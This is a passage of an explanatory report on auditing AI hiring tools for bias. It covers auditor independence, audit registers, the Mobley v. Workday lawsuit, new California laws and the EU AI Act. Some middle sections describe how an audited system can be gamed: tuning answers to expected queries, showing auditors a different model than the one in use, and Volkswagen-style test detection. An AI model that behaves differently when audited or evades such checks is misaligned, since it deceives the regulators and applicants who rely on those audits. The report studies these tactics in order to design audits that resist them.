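Microsoft and IBM improved their software after an outside test embarrassed them, but a law needs rules that also work on companies that outsiders aren't scrutinizing. Raji and colleagues looked for such rules in older kinds of audit, from car emissions tests to factory inspections, and found good evidence for several. Most of these rules prevent only one form of gaming. For instance, even an honest auditor can't audit an employer that has declared itself exempt.

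### Choosing and paying the auditor

A regulator can assign auditors and pay them from a fund that every audited organisation pays into. Employers still bear the cost, but an auditor no longer loses work by reporting a bad result. This reform has the best evidence, because the Gujarat experiment combined it with rechecks and cut false passes by about 80%. Raji and colleagues add evidence from car inspections, where owners who can choose their inspector pick lenient ones and are less likely to return to a station that failed their car. Stations with more chances to sell owners other services also pass more cars that don't meet the emissions standard. This is a reason to stop bias auditors from selling consulting to the companies they audit.

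Assigning auditors prevents organizations from choosing a lenient one, but it loses some expertise, since a newcomer may need a long time to understand how a large company stores its data. Regular rotation has the same drawback. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before, but studies of compulsory rotation have found mixed results.

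The company also still controls the evidence. If it falsifies the data, an auditor with no financial stake will calculate the same perfect impact ratio as a paid one.

### Supervising the auditors

After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress set up a board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Studies cited by Raji and colleagues found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it could not, and that the inspections led some weaker auditors to leave the market. Raji and colleagues suggest a similar board for AI auditors, with the power to set independence rules and discipline firms that break them.

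A board could reduce incompetence as well as dishonesty. In one study, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent. New York's bias auditors, some of whom reportedly guessed applicants' race from their names, could benefit from similar training and review.

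Entry requirements seem to matter less. Several studies found that changes in licensing rules did not meaningfully affect the quality of accountants, and another found that stricter licensing did not improve dental patients' outcomes. Raji and colleagues therefore prefer accreditation by a professional body to a government licence. A licence would also reduce the supply of auditors. But Gujarat's auditors were certified and still made up readings, so accreditation needs to be backed by a credible threat of punishment.

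The US Food and Drug Administration can withdraw an auditor's accreditation if a supplier the auditor certified is later linked to an outbreak of food poisoning. Bad bias audits are seldom exposed by an event like that, so a board that accredits bias auditors would have to look for them by redoing a random sample of audits.

### What the public gets to see

Most AI auditors publish neither their results nor their procedures, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients, according to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024). Raji and colleagues propose a register of all audit reports, with at least a summary available either to everyone or to vetted applicants. If the register also kept old reports, New York's employers could not erase last year's audit by posting a new one at the same web address.

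A register of audits stops companies from hiding bad results only if they have to enter each audit before it begins. Otherwise a company can commission five audits and register only the one with the best results. Medical researchers similarly have to register clinical trials before enrolling patients, so that others can notice when the results never appear.

Publishing audit results has drawbacks. Restaurant grades in ten jurisdictions were inflated, and grading took inspectors away from more serious hazards. A company may also fear that a bad impact ratio will be used against it in a lawsuit. As a compromise, the board that inspects financial auditors publishes the defects it finds in a firm only if the firm doesn't fix them within 12 months. A similar rule would give an employer with an impact ratio of 0.6 a reason to repair its tool instead of hiding the report, although the people it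 had already rejected would never learn about the problem.

The register should also give results for each job and each employer. Pooled results hid 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants in the pymetrics data, and separate results would prevent this. More tests would also produce more false alarms, so a failure should lead to a larger check rather than an automatic penalty. An employer could still split one job into several titles until each has too few applicants to test. To prevent this, a regulator would have to define the job categories.

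### Duties that an employer can't define away

None of this affects avoidance, which was probably the largest failure in New York. The city's test depends on how much weight an employer gives to a tool's score, and the federal government's depends on whether AI was the "principal basis" for a decision. In both cases, only the organisation knows. A law could instead apply whenever software scores, ranks or filters applicants. An employer that gives the score 40% of the weight would then have the same duties as one that gives it a third.

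A broad definition of the tools that need an audit would also cover harmless software, such as a filter that removes applicants for a driving job who have no licence. One solution is to require every employer to file a list of its tools and a signed reason for any exemption, but to require full audits only from employers that have enough applicants and use tools that substantially influence hiring decisions. The regulator could check a random sample of the exemptions by asking how often recruiters had departed from the software's ranking. It is much easier to punish an employer for signing a false statement than for failing to post an audit online.

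Raji and colleagues warn that vague definitions also make audits worse, because the auditor doesn't know what to test. They would rather have an auditor ask whether an advertising platform violates a specific provision of the Fair Housing Act than whether "there is bias". A law can cover many organisations and still give each auditor a narrow question to answer.

They also propose a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, which regulators could use to decide whom to audit. Complaints have been useful in other fields, such as nursing home regulation, where they predicted the results of later inspections. But people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report some problems to city helplines, so a regulator that relied on complaints alone would tend to neglect the groups most likely to suffer discrimination.

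### Protecting outsiders and whistleblowers

Raji and colleagues mainly argue that audits need auditors the company didn't choose. If a company picks and pays its auditor, decides what the auditor may see and has few duties after the audit, they argue, the result may be no better than an audit by its own staff. Outsiders choose their own questions, have no contract to lose and can keep checking. Repeated outside audits showed that Facebook was still delivering job and housing advertisements in a discriminatory way after it had said it would stop.

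Researchers and civil society groups that investigate companies' systems from outside currently take legal risks. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its advertisements, Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch, and the face recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups. Companies can also invoke American anti-hacking law against researchers who collect data from websites automatically.

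A law could protect people who test systems in good faith. Raji and colleagues would extend access to journalists, law firms and public-interest groups as well as academics, who tend to choose questions that are new enough to publish. In return, an auditor who sold a company's information to a competitor or broke privacy rules would lose their credentials. This protection works against avoidance and deception, because an outsider can find a tool that nobody declared or notice that a tool gives ordinary users different answers than it gives the auditor. It helps less with hiring, where outsiders can't see whom an employer rejected. They can send fictitious applications, but those waste recruiters' time.

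Employees are more likely to know when an auditor has seen the wrong model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* recounts that around 2017 Facebook's software gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes when ranking posts. The company's data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower.

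### What each kind of access lets an auditor check

Auditors can also ask for inside access and outcome data. Inside access means access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its answers) and the ability to run or retrain it. Outcome data are records of the decisions a system made about real people and, ideally, what happened to them afterwards.

| Access | What the auditor can check | What the auditor still can't tell |
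|---|---|---|
| Black-box queries | Whether a different name changes the decision, and how the tool treats cases the auditor wrote | Why it answers as it does, and whether applicants get the same answers |
| Inside access | Each component separately, and hidden behaviour that ordinary tests rarely trigger | Who applies, and what recruiters do with the score |
| Documents and training data | What the developers trained the model to predict, and which tests they ran | How the finished model behaves |
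| Outcome data | Selection rates in real use, and sometimes whether the tool picks good candidates | What caused a gap |

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that querying a system is not enough to audit it rigorously. A system can receive so many inputs that an auditor has to guess which ones matter. The auditor also can't separate a model from the filters around it, so a filter could hide the model's bias. A developer who knows what the auditor will ask can correct those answers without fixing the underlying problem.

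Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, replied that black-box access is "often sufficient". They compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car, from which a buyer can learn a lot without anyone taking the engine apart. Their best argument is that two models with the same design or the same training data can behave very differently, so an auditor has to test the finished product. Black-box tests are also cheap, reveal few trade secrets and still work after a company rebuilds its model. The later version of their paper, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, is more cautious and calls black-box access the minimum an auditor should have.

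The two papers are therefore closer than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues would keep black-box tests, and Cen and Alur accept that such tests can't show what a developer intended. They mainly disagree about how much access an auditor should get by default.

Cen and Alur write that people can behave differently when an auditor is watching, whereas black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the AI would behave in practice. This is too optimistic, because it is true only if the auditor is querying the system in use. Even if the software can't detect an audit, its owner can send the auditor's questions to a different model. Inside access doesn't solve this problem either, since a company can hand over the weights of a model it never uses.

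Outcome data are probably more useful for bias audits than a model's weights. Researchers found the flaw in the health-care algorithm and the gaps at pymetrics by studying records of real people. The case for inside access is stronger for large language models, whose behaviour can change with small details of a prompt.

Auditors can examine a model without taking anything away, which addresses companies' objection that access exposes their secrets. Casper and colleagues describe arrangements in which an auditor can run any analysis on a model but can't copy it, or works in a secure room under a legal duty of confidentiality. NIST already tests face recognition software through a controlled interface.

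Few such arrangements exist. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 390 tools for auditors and reports interviews with 35 people who do or support audits. It lists 126 tools for analysing a system's performance but only 13 for giving auditors access to a company's models or data. The interviewees struggled to get uncompromised data.

### Fixing which model the auditor tested

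A cryptographic commitment makes it much harder for a company to swap models after an audit. It relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. With the common function SHA-256, the fingerprint is 64 characters long. Changing a single weight in the model produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. The process would work like this:

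1. The company combines its model with a long random number and calculates the fingerprint. The random number prevents outsiders from guessing what a simple model contains and checking their guess.
2. It publishes the fingerprint in the audit register before the audit starts.
3. The auditor receives the model and the random number, recalculates the fingerprint, and tests the model only if the two match.
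4. Months later, an inspector picks past applicants at random, runs the same model on their applications and compares the results with the decisions they received.

Without the last step, a company could commit to a fair model and use another. The inspector needs to check only a small number of cases. If the company decided 5% of applications differently from the committed model, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of those applications about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

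If inspectors keep checking the model's fingerprint, a company can't secretly change the model and reverse hundreds of decisions after an auditor has checked 400. It can still change the model, but the inspectors would know. The fingerprint has to cover everything that affects a decision, including the cut-off score and, for a language model, the prompt. Otherwise the company could secretly change the prompt and leave the weights alone.

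Calculating a fingerprint costs almost nothing, but keeping old versions and complete records is expensive, and so is deciding which updates require a new audit. A vendor that updates its model every week can't pay for a full audit each time, so a regulator might require a short automatic test for small changes.

### Proving fairness without revealing the model

A company may refuse to show its model even to an auditor. A zero-knowledge proof lets it convince others that a statement about secret information is true without revealing the information. For a hiring tool, the statement might be: "Among these 1,000 test applicants, the model with this fingerprint selects women at no less than four-fifths the rate for men."

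Suppose the test contains 500 women and 500 men. The company publishes the model's fingerprint before the auditor chooses the applicants, so that the company can't tailor the model to them. The company then runs the model and writes out the calculation as a list of equations. The equations cover every multiplication inside the model, the comparison of each score with the cut-off, and a final check that 5 × (women selected) is at least 4 × (men selected).

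Checking every equation would reveal the model, so many proof systems combine the equations into polynomials, which are expressions such as x³ + 2x + 5. Two particular polynomials are identical if the company did every step correctly and different if it cheated anywhere. Two different polynomials of degree d (the highest power of x) can agree at no more than d values of x.

The company commits to the polynomials, and the auditor then picks a random value of x and checks whether they are equal there. If the polynomials have a degree of one billion and the auditor picks from 2¹²⁸ possible values, a false proof has less than one chance in 10²⁹ of passing. The company also mixes random numbers into its answers so that the auditor learns only that the model passed, not its weights or whom it selected.

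Proving a model's fairness is difficult because it takes so much computing. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proved a fairness property of a model with 47 million weights in 343 seconds, when earlier methods could handle only hundreds or thousands of weights. It saved time by calculating a limit on the model's unfairness from its weights and some summary statistics, without running the model on individual applicants. The proof therefore doesn't give the impact ratio that New York's law requires.

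Language models are much larger. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, a test with 1,000 applicants could take 250 hours on one machine. The method already looks practical for a simple scoring tool, but for a large language model it would usually be cheaper to let an auditor inspect the model in a secure room.

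Neither a commitment nor a proof can show that the input data are genuine. The New York auditor who generated applicants' scores at random could have attached a valid proof that the results were calculated correctly from those scores. A company could also alter applications before they reach the committed model, for instance by deducting two years' experience from people in certain neighbourhoods, and the proof that the model processed them correctly would still be valid.

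To guard against gaming, the auditor has to choose the test cases, and someone has to compare the company's records with what applicants actually sent. Each applicant could automatically receive a receipt containing a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from their application. An inspector could ask a random sample of applicants for their receipts and check whether they match the company's files.

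### What California enacted

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors, neither of which requires anyone to have an audit. Several earlier bills would have made independent audits compulsory, but none had become law by July, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

The first law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register with the state's Government Operations Agency from January 1, 2029. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. It isn't clear that a simple calculation of impact ratios would count as such an audit. Auditors must list any certifications they hold, but they don't have to pass an exam under the law.

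The audited company can choose and pay its auditor, since "reasonable compensation" is not by itself a conflict of interest. The law does impose some limits:

- An auditor may not audit its own work, or have any other interest likely to impair its independence.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the audited company while working on the audit. An earlier version of the bill extended this ban for 12 months afterwards.
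- Nobody may work on an audit if they had a major role in its subject as the company's employee during the previous 12 months.

Licensed accountants are exempt from these limits if they follow their own profession's rules. An auditor that breaks the law can lose its registration, and the agency can refer the case to the Attorney General.

The register will list auditors but not their audits. The auditor gives its report to the client and keeps a copy for ten years, but the law doesn't require either of them to publish it. The report must disclose any gaps in the auditor's access, which helps only those who can read it. The law's whistleblower protections cover only an auditor's own employees who report that the auditor is breaking the rules. They don't cover an engineer at the audited company who knows that the auditor tested the wrong model.

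The second law, SB 813, creates a higher status for auditors with proven expertise, called "independent verification organizations". GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the signed text. Companies, universities and non-profits can all apply, and the agency must set the criteria by January 1, 2028. Verification organizations may charge the company they assess market-rate fees, as long as the fees don't depend on the result. That rules out a bonus for a pass, but an auditor can still hope that a satisfied client will hire it again.

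SB 813 gives an audited company only a small legal benefit. If somebody sues the company over harm from its AI, an audit done to a standard identified under the bill is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The 2025 version would have gone further. Private bodies would have certified that developers took heightened care, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)*. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026) describes a legal presumption that might have shielded certified developers in civil suits. Dropping this was wise, because protection from lawsuits would have made a lenient auditor very valuable to developers.

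Business groups opposed both bills at various stages. Citizen Portal reported that the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of AB 1405 "premature" because, without clear standards, a register would encourage inconsistent or questionable audits and breed distrust. TechNet, a technology trade group, feared that companies would face conflicting standards in different states. The Chamber also doubted that the seven-member commission proposed in SB 813 could understand every industry that uses AI. The final law has no commission and relies on the agency and on working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency expected an earlier version of the auditor scheme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

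The Chamber's point about standards is fair. AB 1405 tells auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist, and few exist for bias audits. But the law's larger weakness is that it regulates who may call themselves an auditor, which did little good in Gujarat, and still lets clients choose and pay their auditors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an alternative to legislators. The AI company Anthropic had proposed paying evaluators of the most advanced AI models from government or pooled funds, so that they don't depend financially on any one developer.

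## Could liability or approval before use do what audits do not?

California's new laws regulate auditors, but an employer with a bad audit can keep using its tool. Liability and approval rules are stronger. Under liability, an organisation pays if its system discriminates, whatever the result of its audit. Under an approval rule, it can't use the system until it has shown that the system is acceptable. But people can sue only if they suspect that software screened them and can get the data to prove discrimination. Approval depends on tests that companies can game.

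### What a rejected applicant has to prove

Suppose the parcel company's tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for warehouse jobs, and a woman it rejected sues for disparate impact. She must first show that the gap is too large to attribute to chance. That is easy here, because chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 200 tries. She must also show that the tool caused the gap, rather than something else, such as a recruiter's phone calls.

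The company can reply that the tool measures something the job requires. The law firm Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a rule that employees must be able to lift 100 pounds. Such a rule may exclude more women than men, and it is unlawful unless business necessity justifies it. If warehouse workers lift 100-pound parcels alone, the company may win on this point. The applicant can still win the case by naming an equally effective practice that excludes fewer women but the company refuses to adopt. She might propose giving workers a trolley and testing them on a lighter load.

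A certificate doesn't settle any of these questions, because they concern what happened to applicants and why. Good overall results don't settle them either, as the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut had used a written exam to decide which employees it would consider for promotion. The exam was passed by 26 of 48 Black candidates and 206 of 259 White candidates, which gives an impact ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the White ones, and argued that the final result offset the exam's effect. The Court disagreed, because the law protects individuals, and the exam had already eliminated some of them when the state chose whom to promote.

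An employer with a good pooled audit is in a similar situation. Dunham (2026) points out in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* that under American law, adverse impact is assessed one position at a time. Someone who applied for one of the 82 pymetrics positions with adverse impact on Black applicants could therefore sue over that position, even though the vendor's pooled ratio was 0.90.

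The penalties are limited, however. A person who wins a disparate-impact case under Title VII can receive back pay or a court order to change the practice, but not punitive damages. Age claims come under a different law, and an employer can defeat one by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity.

### Derek Mobley's case against Workday

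The most important test of liability for hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in San Francisco. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. Some rejections arrived within hours, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026). His résumé names Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which his lawyers say could have indicated his race.

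Mobley complained to the EEOC in June 2021 and sued in February 2023, after the agency dismissed his complaint, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. Other applicants have since joined him. The case now covers race, sex, age and disability, and more than 15,000 people have signed up to the age claim.

One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's résumé with the job posting and tells the employer whether the match is strong, good, fair or low. Two more came from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024. The complaint also alleges that Workday's tools incorporate pymetrics assessments. Workday told the court that the connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI.

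Workday's main defence is that it sells software and its customers do the hiring. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acts as its customers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting some applicants and recommending others. She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by date of birth before removing everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program plays no part in deciding whom to hire. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, concludes that Workday is answerable only for what its own AI does, and employers for any criteria they choose themselves.

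The ruling was partly meant to avoid a loophole, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Without the ruling, applicants harmed by a vendor's biased model might be able to sue only the hundreds of separate employers using it, each with a small share of the evidence. But Lin was deciding only whether the allegations could go forward, and she dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose.

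In May 2025 Judge Lin let people over 40 join the age claim as a group. She reasoned in her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that they shared one central question, whether Workday's system had a disparate impact on older applicants. Workday had warned that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that if so, it was because Workday was accused of discriminating against so many applicants.

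Three rulings in 2026 also went against Workday:

- On March 6 Lin held that job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite, according to HR Dive (2026).
- On June 22 she allowed claims under California law. The law firm Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* explains that these can cover applicants in other states, because they concern what Workday did in California.
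- In July she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records.

The applicants asked on September 14 to bring the rest of the case as a class action. Workday opposed this on November 10 and also asked Lin to break up the age group. It argues that two companies built the disputed features, that each customer configures them differently, and that the court would have to examine Workday's role job by job. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. More than five years after Mobley first complained, no court has decided whether the software discriminates.

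### What the lawsuit has uncovered

In discovery, the stage before trial, each side must give the other relevant documents, and witnesses testify under oath. An auditor usually sees only what the client agrees to show, but a judge can order a company to hand over its internal emails. Discovery could reveal facts that no audit in New York revealed, such as which employers switched a feature on, how much weight recruiters gave it, and whether anyone at the vendor knew about a disparity.

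Discovery in the Workday case has produced some of this. In 2025 the court told the two sides to agree on a date for Workday to hand over a list of customers that had enabled the HiredScore features. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ordered Workday to hand over the reports it had filed with federal agencies on the make-up of its own workforce. Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring, so these reports could show what it knew about possible disparities.

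But Beeler refused to order the release of what the applicants most needed, Workday's bias tests of Candidate Skills Match and data on the people who had applied to Workday's customers. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain that attorney-client privilege covered the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. In July the court found that Workday didn't possess the customers' data, even though it was on Workday's servers, because it was in password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts bar it from freely entering. Some of those customers had told the applicants' lawyers to get the data from Workday.

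Workday now uses these gaps in its defence. In its November filings, it says the applicants' own expert did not analyse age, because the discovery data contained no ages, and would not give an opinion on what caused any disparity. By contrast, pymetrics voluntarily gave academics records of 4.2 million applications, which is far more useful evidence than Mobley's lawyers seem to have obtained through the court.

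The plaintiffs' lawyers were partly to blame. They received a customer list in October 2025, but by January they hadn't subpoenaed any employers. Lin's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) said there was strong evidence that they had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. A case this large needs lawyers who can afford years of unpaid work, and few rejected applicants can find them.

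Applicants also seldom know that they have a case. Someone who wants to sue under Title VII must usually complain to the EEOC within 180 days, or 300 in states with their own agency, but a rejection email doesn't mention software. The court's *Notice of Tentative Ruling* explains that people who wanted to join the age claim had to type in employers' names from memory because Workday's customer list was confidential. According to Workday, applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Workday cites this as a reason to doubt the claims, but it also shows that applicants can't tell from their own experience whether AI screened them.

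### An audit can help either side

No federal rule makes a clean audit a complete defence. California's rules on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, treat bias testing as evidence that either side can use. A court can consider how thorough and recent the testing was, what it found and how the employer responded. A careful test helps an employer that fixed the problem. A test that found a ratio of 0.6, followed by no action, helps the applicant. (SB 813, California's new law on expert auditors, likewise makes some audits relevant without making them conclusive.)

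The Workday ruling gives companies a reason to keep their tests secret. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for defence lawyers, recommends that lawyers design confidential tests from the start and keep them separate from those done for regulators. Beeler decided that Workday had not given up the privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet", because it had not used the results to defend itself in court. A company that argues in court that its tests found no bias will probably have to hand over the data behind them.

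A company could therefore run a private test, learn that its tool fails, and publish a separate audit that uses a more flattering measure. Without privilege, companies might not test at all, or might not ask a lawyer what to do about a bad result, but that risk doesn't justify letting a company advertise its testing while it withholds the results. Lawmakers can avoid some of the problem by requiring companies to submit tests to a regulator, since documents prepared for a regulator are much harder to keep privileged.

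### Federal agencies withdraw and states carry on

The EEOC supported Mobley early in the case, citing hiring-software guidance that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the agency and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws.

The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion went beyond changing priorities by treating disparate impact as a way to "smoke out intentional discrimination" (quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional*, 2026). On that reading, an employer is liable only when unequal results strongly suggest that it meant to discriminate. Most biased software would create no liability, because a model can copy past hiring patterns without anyone intending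 it to.

The opinion binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out, so applicants can still sue. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) predicts that future challenges to disparate-impact liability will use the opinion's arguments. The opinion has also made it harder for some companies to decide whether to keep testing for bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

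Useful data may disappear too. On July 21, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the yearly reports in which employers give the race and sex of their workers, according to Bricker Graydon's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements*. Workday's own reports were among the few useful documents that Beeler ordered it to produce. The federal retreat also removes the party best placed to help applicants who don't know that software rejected them, because a federal agency can investigate an employer without waiting for an applicant to suspect it.

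States can fill part of the gap. California regulators say existing discrimination law applies fully to automated hiring, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026). Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring. Littler's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* reports that Colorado will collect workforce data in the old federal format from July 2027, even if the federal government stops collecting it. If Lin's June ruling survives an appeal, California law could protect applicants across the country from vendors based in California. People screened by a vendor in a state with weaker laws would depend on federal claims or the law where they live.

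### Making the developer prove its case first

Lawsuits come after the harm. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, two law professors, argued in *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that developers should need a licence before anyone uses their high-risk systems. To get one, a developer would have to show that its system was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate for its purpose and correctable. If the evidence was unclear, the system would stay off the market.

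A licence would therefore end the advantage that a company with little data has in an ordinary audit. If a tool's true selection rate is 50% for both men and women, the sample-size formula given earlier implies that its developer would need about 1,570 people of each sex for an 80% chance of proving that the women's rate is no more than five percentage points below the men's.

Licensing would also cover questions that bias audits leave out, such as whether a tool is accurate. Choosing applicants by coin toss would pass a test for discrimination but fail one for accuracy. The developer of a balloon-popping game would also have to justify using it to choose accountants. Neither study of pymetrics could assess whether such a use was justified.

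The proposal depends on an agency with the staff to judge the evidence and the independence to refuse approval. Canadian government departments and New York's police have a conflict of interest because they write the assessments of systems they want to use. A licensing agency could avoid that conflict but would face lobbying from companies and pressure from politicians who want new technology quickly.

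### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, is the closest existing law to a licensing system. It bans a few practices and lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, education and welfare benefits. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, must manage its risks, examine its training data for bias, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Before selling the system, the provider must complete a "conformity assessment" to show that it has met these duties.

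For most of these uses, the provider does the assessment itself:

| System | Who checks it before sale | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit, welfare and most other listed uses | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider, if it fully follows official EU standards; otherwise an outside body | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices | Whoever that law requires, often an outside body | August 2, 2028 |

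The original dates were August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products. Amendments in 2026 postponed them, largely because the technical standards weren't ready.

Malgieri and Pasquale saw the draft Act as a first step towards licensing and wanted it to cover more systems and make providers disclose more of their justifications. The final law is still far from what they proposed. A vendor like Workday will be able to sell a hiring tool in Europe after checking its own compliance, without any agency's approval. Its incentive to be honest comes from enforcement after the sale, when authorities can demand documents and data, order it to withdraw a system, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These penalties would worry a large vendor much more than New York's $1,500 a day, if the authorities have the staff to investigate.

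Providers can still avoid these duties, though less easily than in New York. A provider can declare that a system on the list isn't high-risk because it does only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence decisions. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, for example by predicting how well they would do a job, so software that scores applicants should rarely qualify. A larger gap exempts most systems already on sale when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. Providers therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027 and describe later changes as small.

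### Cheating an approval test

The Environmental Protection Agency used tests that Volkswagen's software could detect when it certified the company's diesel cars for sale.

The outside bodies that the AI Act relies on have failed as well. These "notified bodies" are mostly private firms authorised by governments, and the provider chooses and pays its own, as plants in Gujarat did with their auditors. The French company PIP sold breast implants across Europe with a notified body's approval while filling them with industrial silicone. That body, TÜV Rheinland, visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the devices, although they had to act on signs of a problem. EU law now requires surprise inspections for medical devices.

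Approval before use is also limited because the system has no real applicants yet, so even an honest developer has to test it on past data or volunteers. Pymetrics's models passed a test on a reference group of past players, but some of the models later disadvantaged Black applicants. An agency could license a tool for a trial period, require outcome data for each job and withdraw the licence if a gap between groups appeared. This would be much stronger than a single test, but the company would still hold the records, so the agency would need to check a sample of them with applicants.

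Approval could make lawsuits easier, because it produces documents that a court can order a company to hand over. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would have helped people harmed by high-risk AI get such evidence, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### What it would cost

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that the high-risk duties would add €6,000–7,000 to the cost of a typical system worth €170,000, and that checking compliance would add another €3,000–7,500. Together, these costs are roughly 5–9% of the system's price. A company without a quality-management system would pay far more. A study for the Commission estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000–330,000, and maintaining it about €71,000 a year.

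The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, used that study to predict that the law would cost €31 billion over five years. It warned that a small firm with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. The study's researchers replied that this was exaggerated, because their highest figures were for companies that had no quality controls. All these numbers are forecasts from before the law was final, and nobody can measure the real costs until the duties apply.

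The cost to small firms is a stronger objection than the total cost. Setting up a quality system costs about the same however many customers a vendor has. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, so a €330,000 system would cost about €29 per customer. A start-up with 20 customers would have to recover €16,500 from each. Strict approval could therefore leave the market to a few large vendors, and an applicant rejected by one vendor's model would have fewer employers left to try. The Act gives small firms simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines, but a small vendor's tool can harm the people it screens as much as a large vendor's can.

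Delay harms applicants too. Medical devices already need outside approval in Europe, which commonly takes more than a year. If a vendor had to wait that long to replace a biased model, employers would keep using the old one. The AI Act partly avoids this by letting a provider describe planned changes in its original assessment, so that it doesn't have to repeat the assessment for each one. A licensing agency could also approve urgent repairs provisionally, though it would have to check that vendors weren't presenting ordinary updates as repairs.

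## What would an outright ban require?

A licensing agency would let developers sell a hiring tool once they had met its conditions, but some critics think that certain systems shouldn't be used however well they perform. If a law bans a system, nobody has to measure its bias, so there is no measurement to game. Agencies can still get around a ban. Police in San Francisco and Austin got face searches from other agencies after their cities had banned the technology. Several places have since weakened or repealed their bans.

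### The argument against relying on audits

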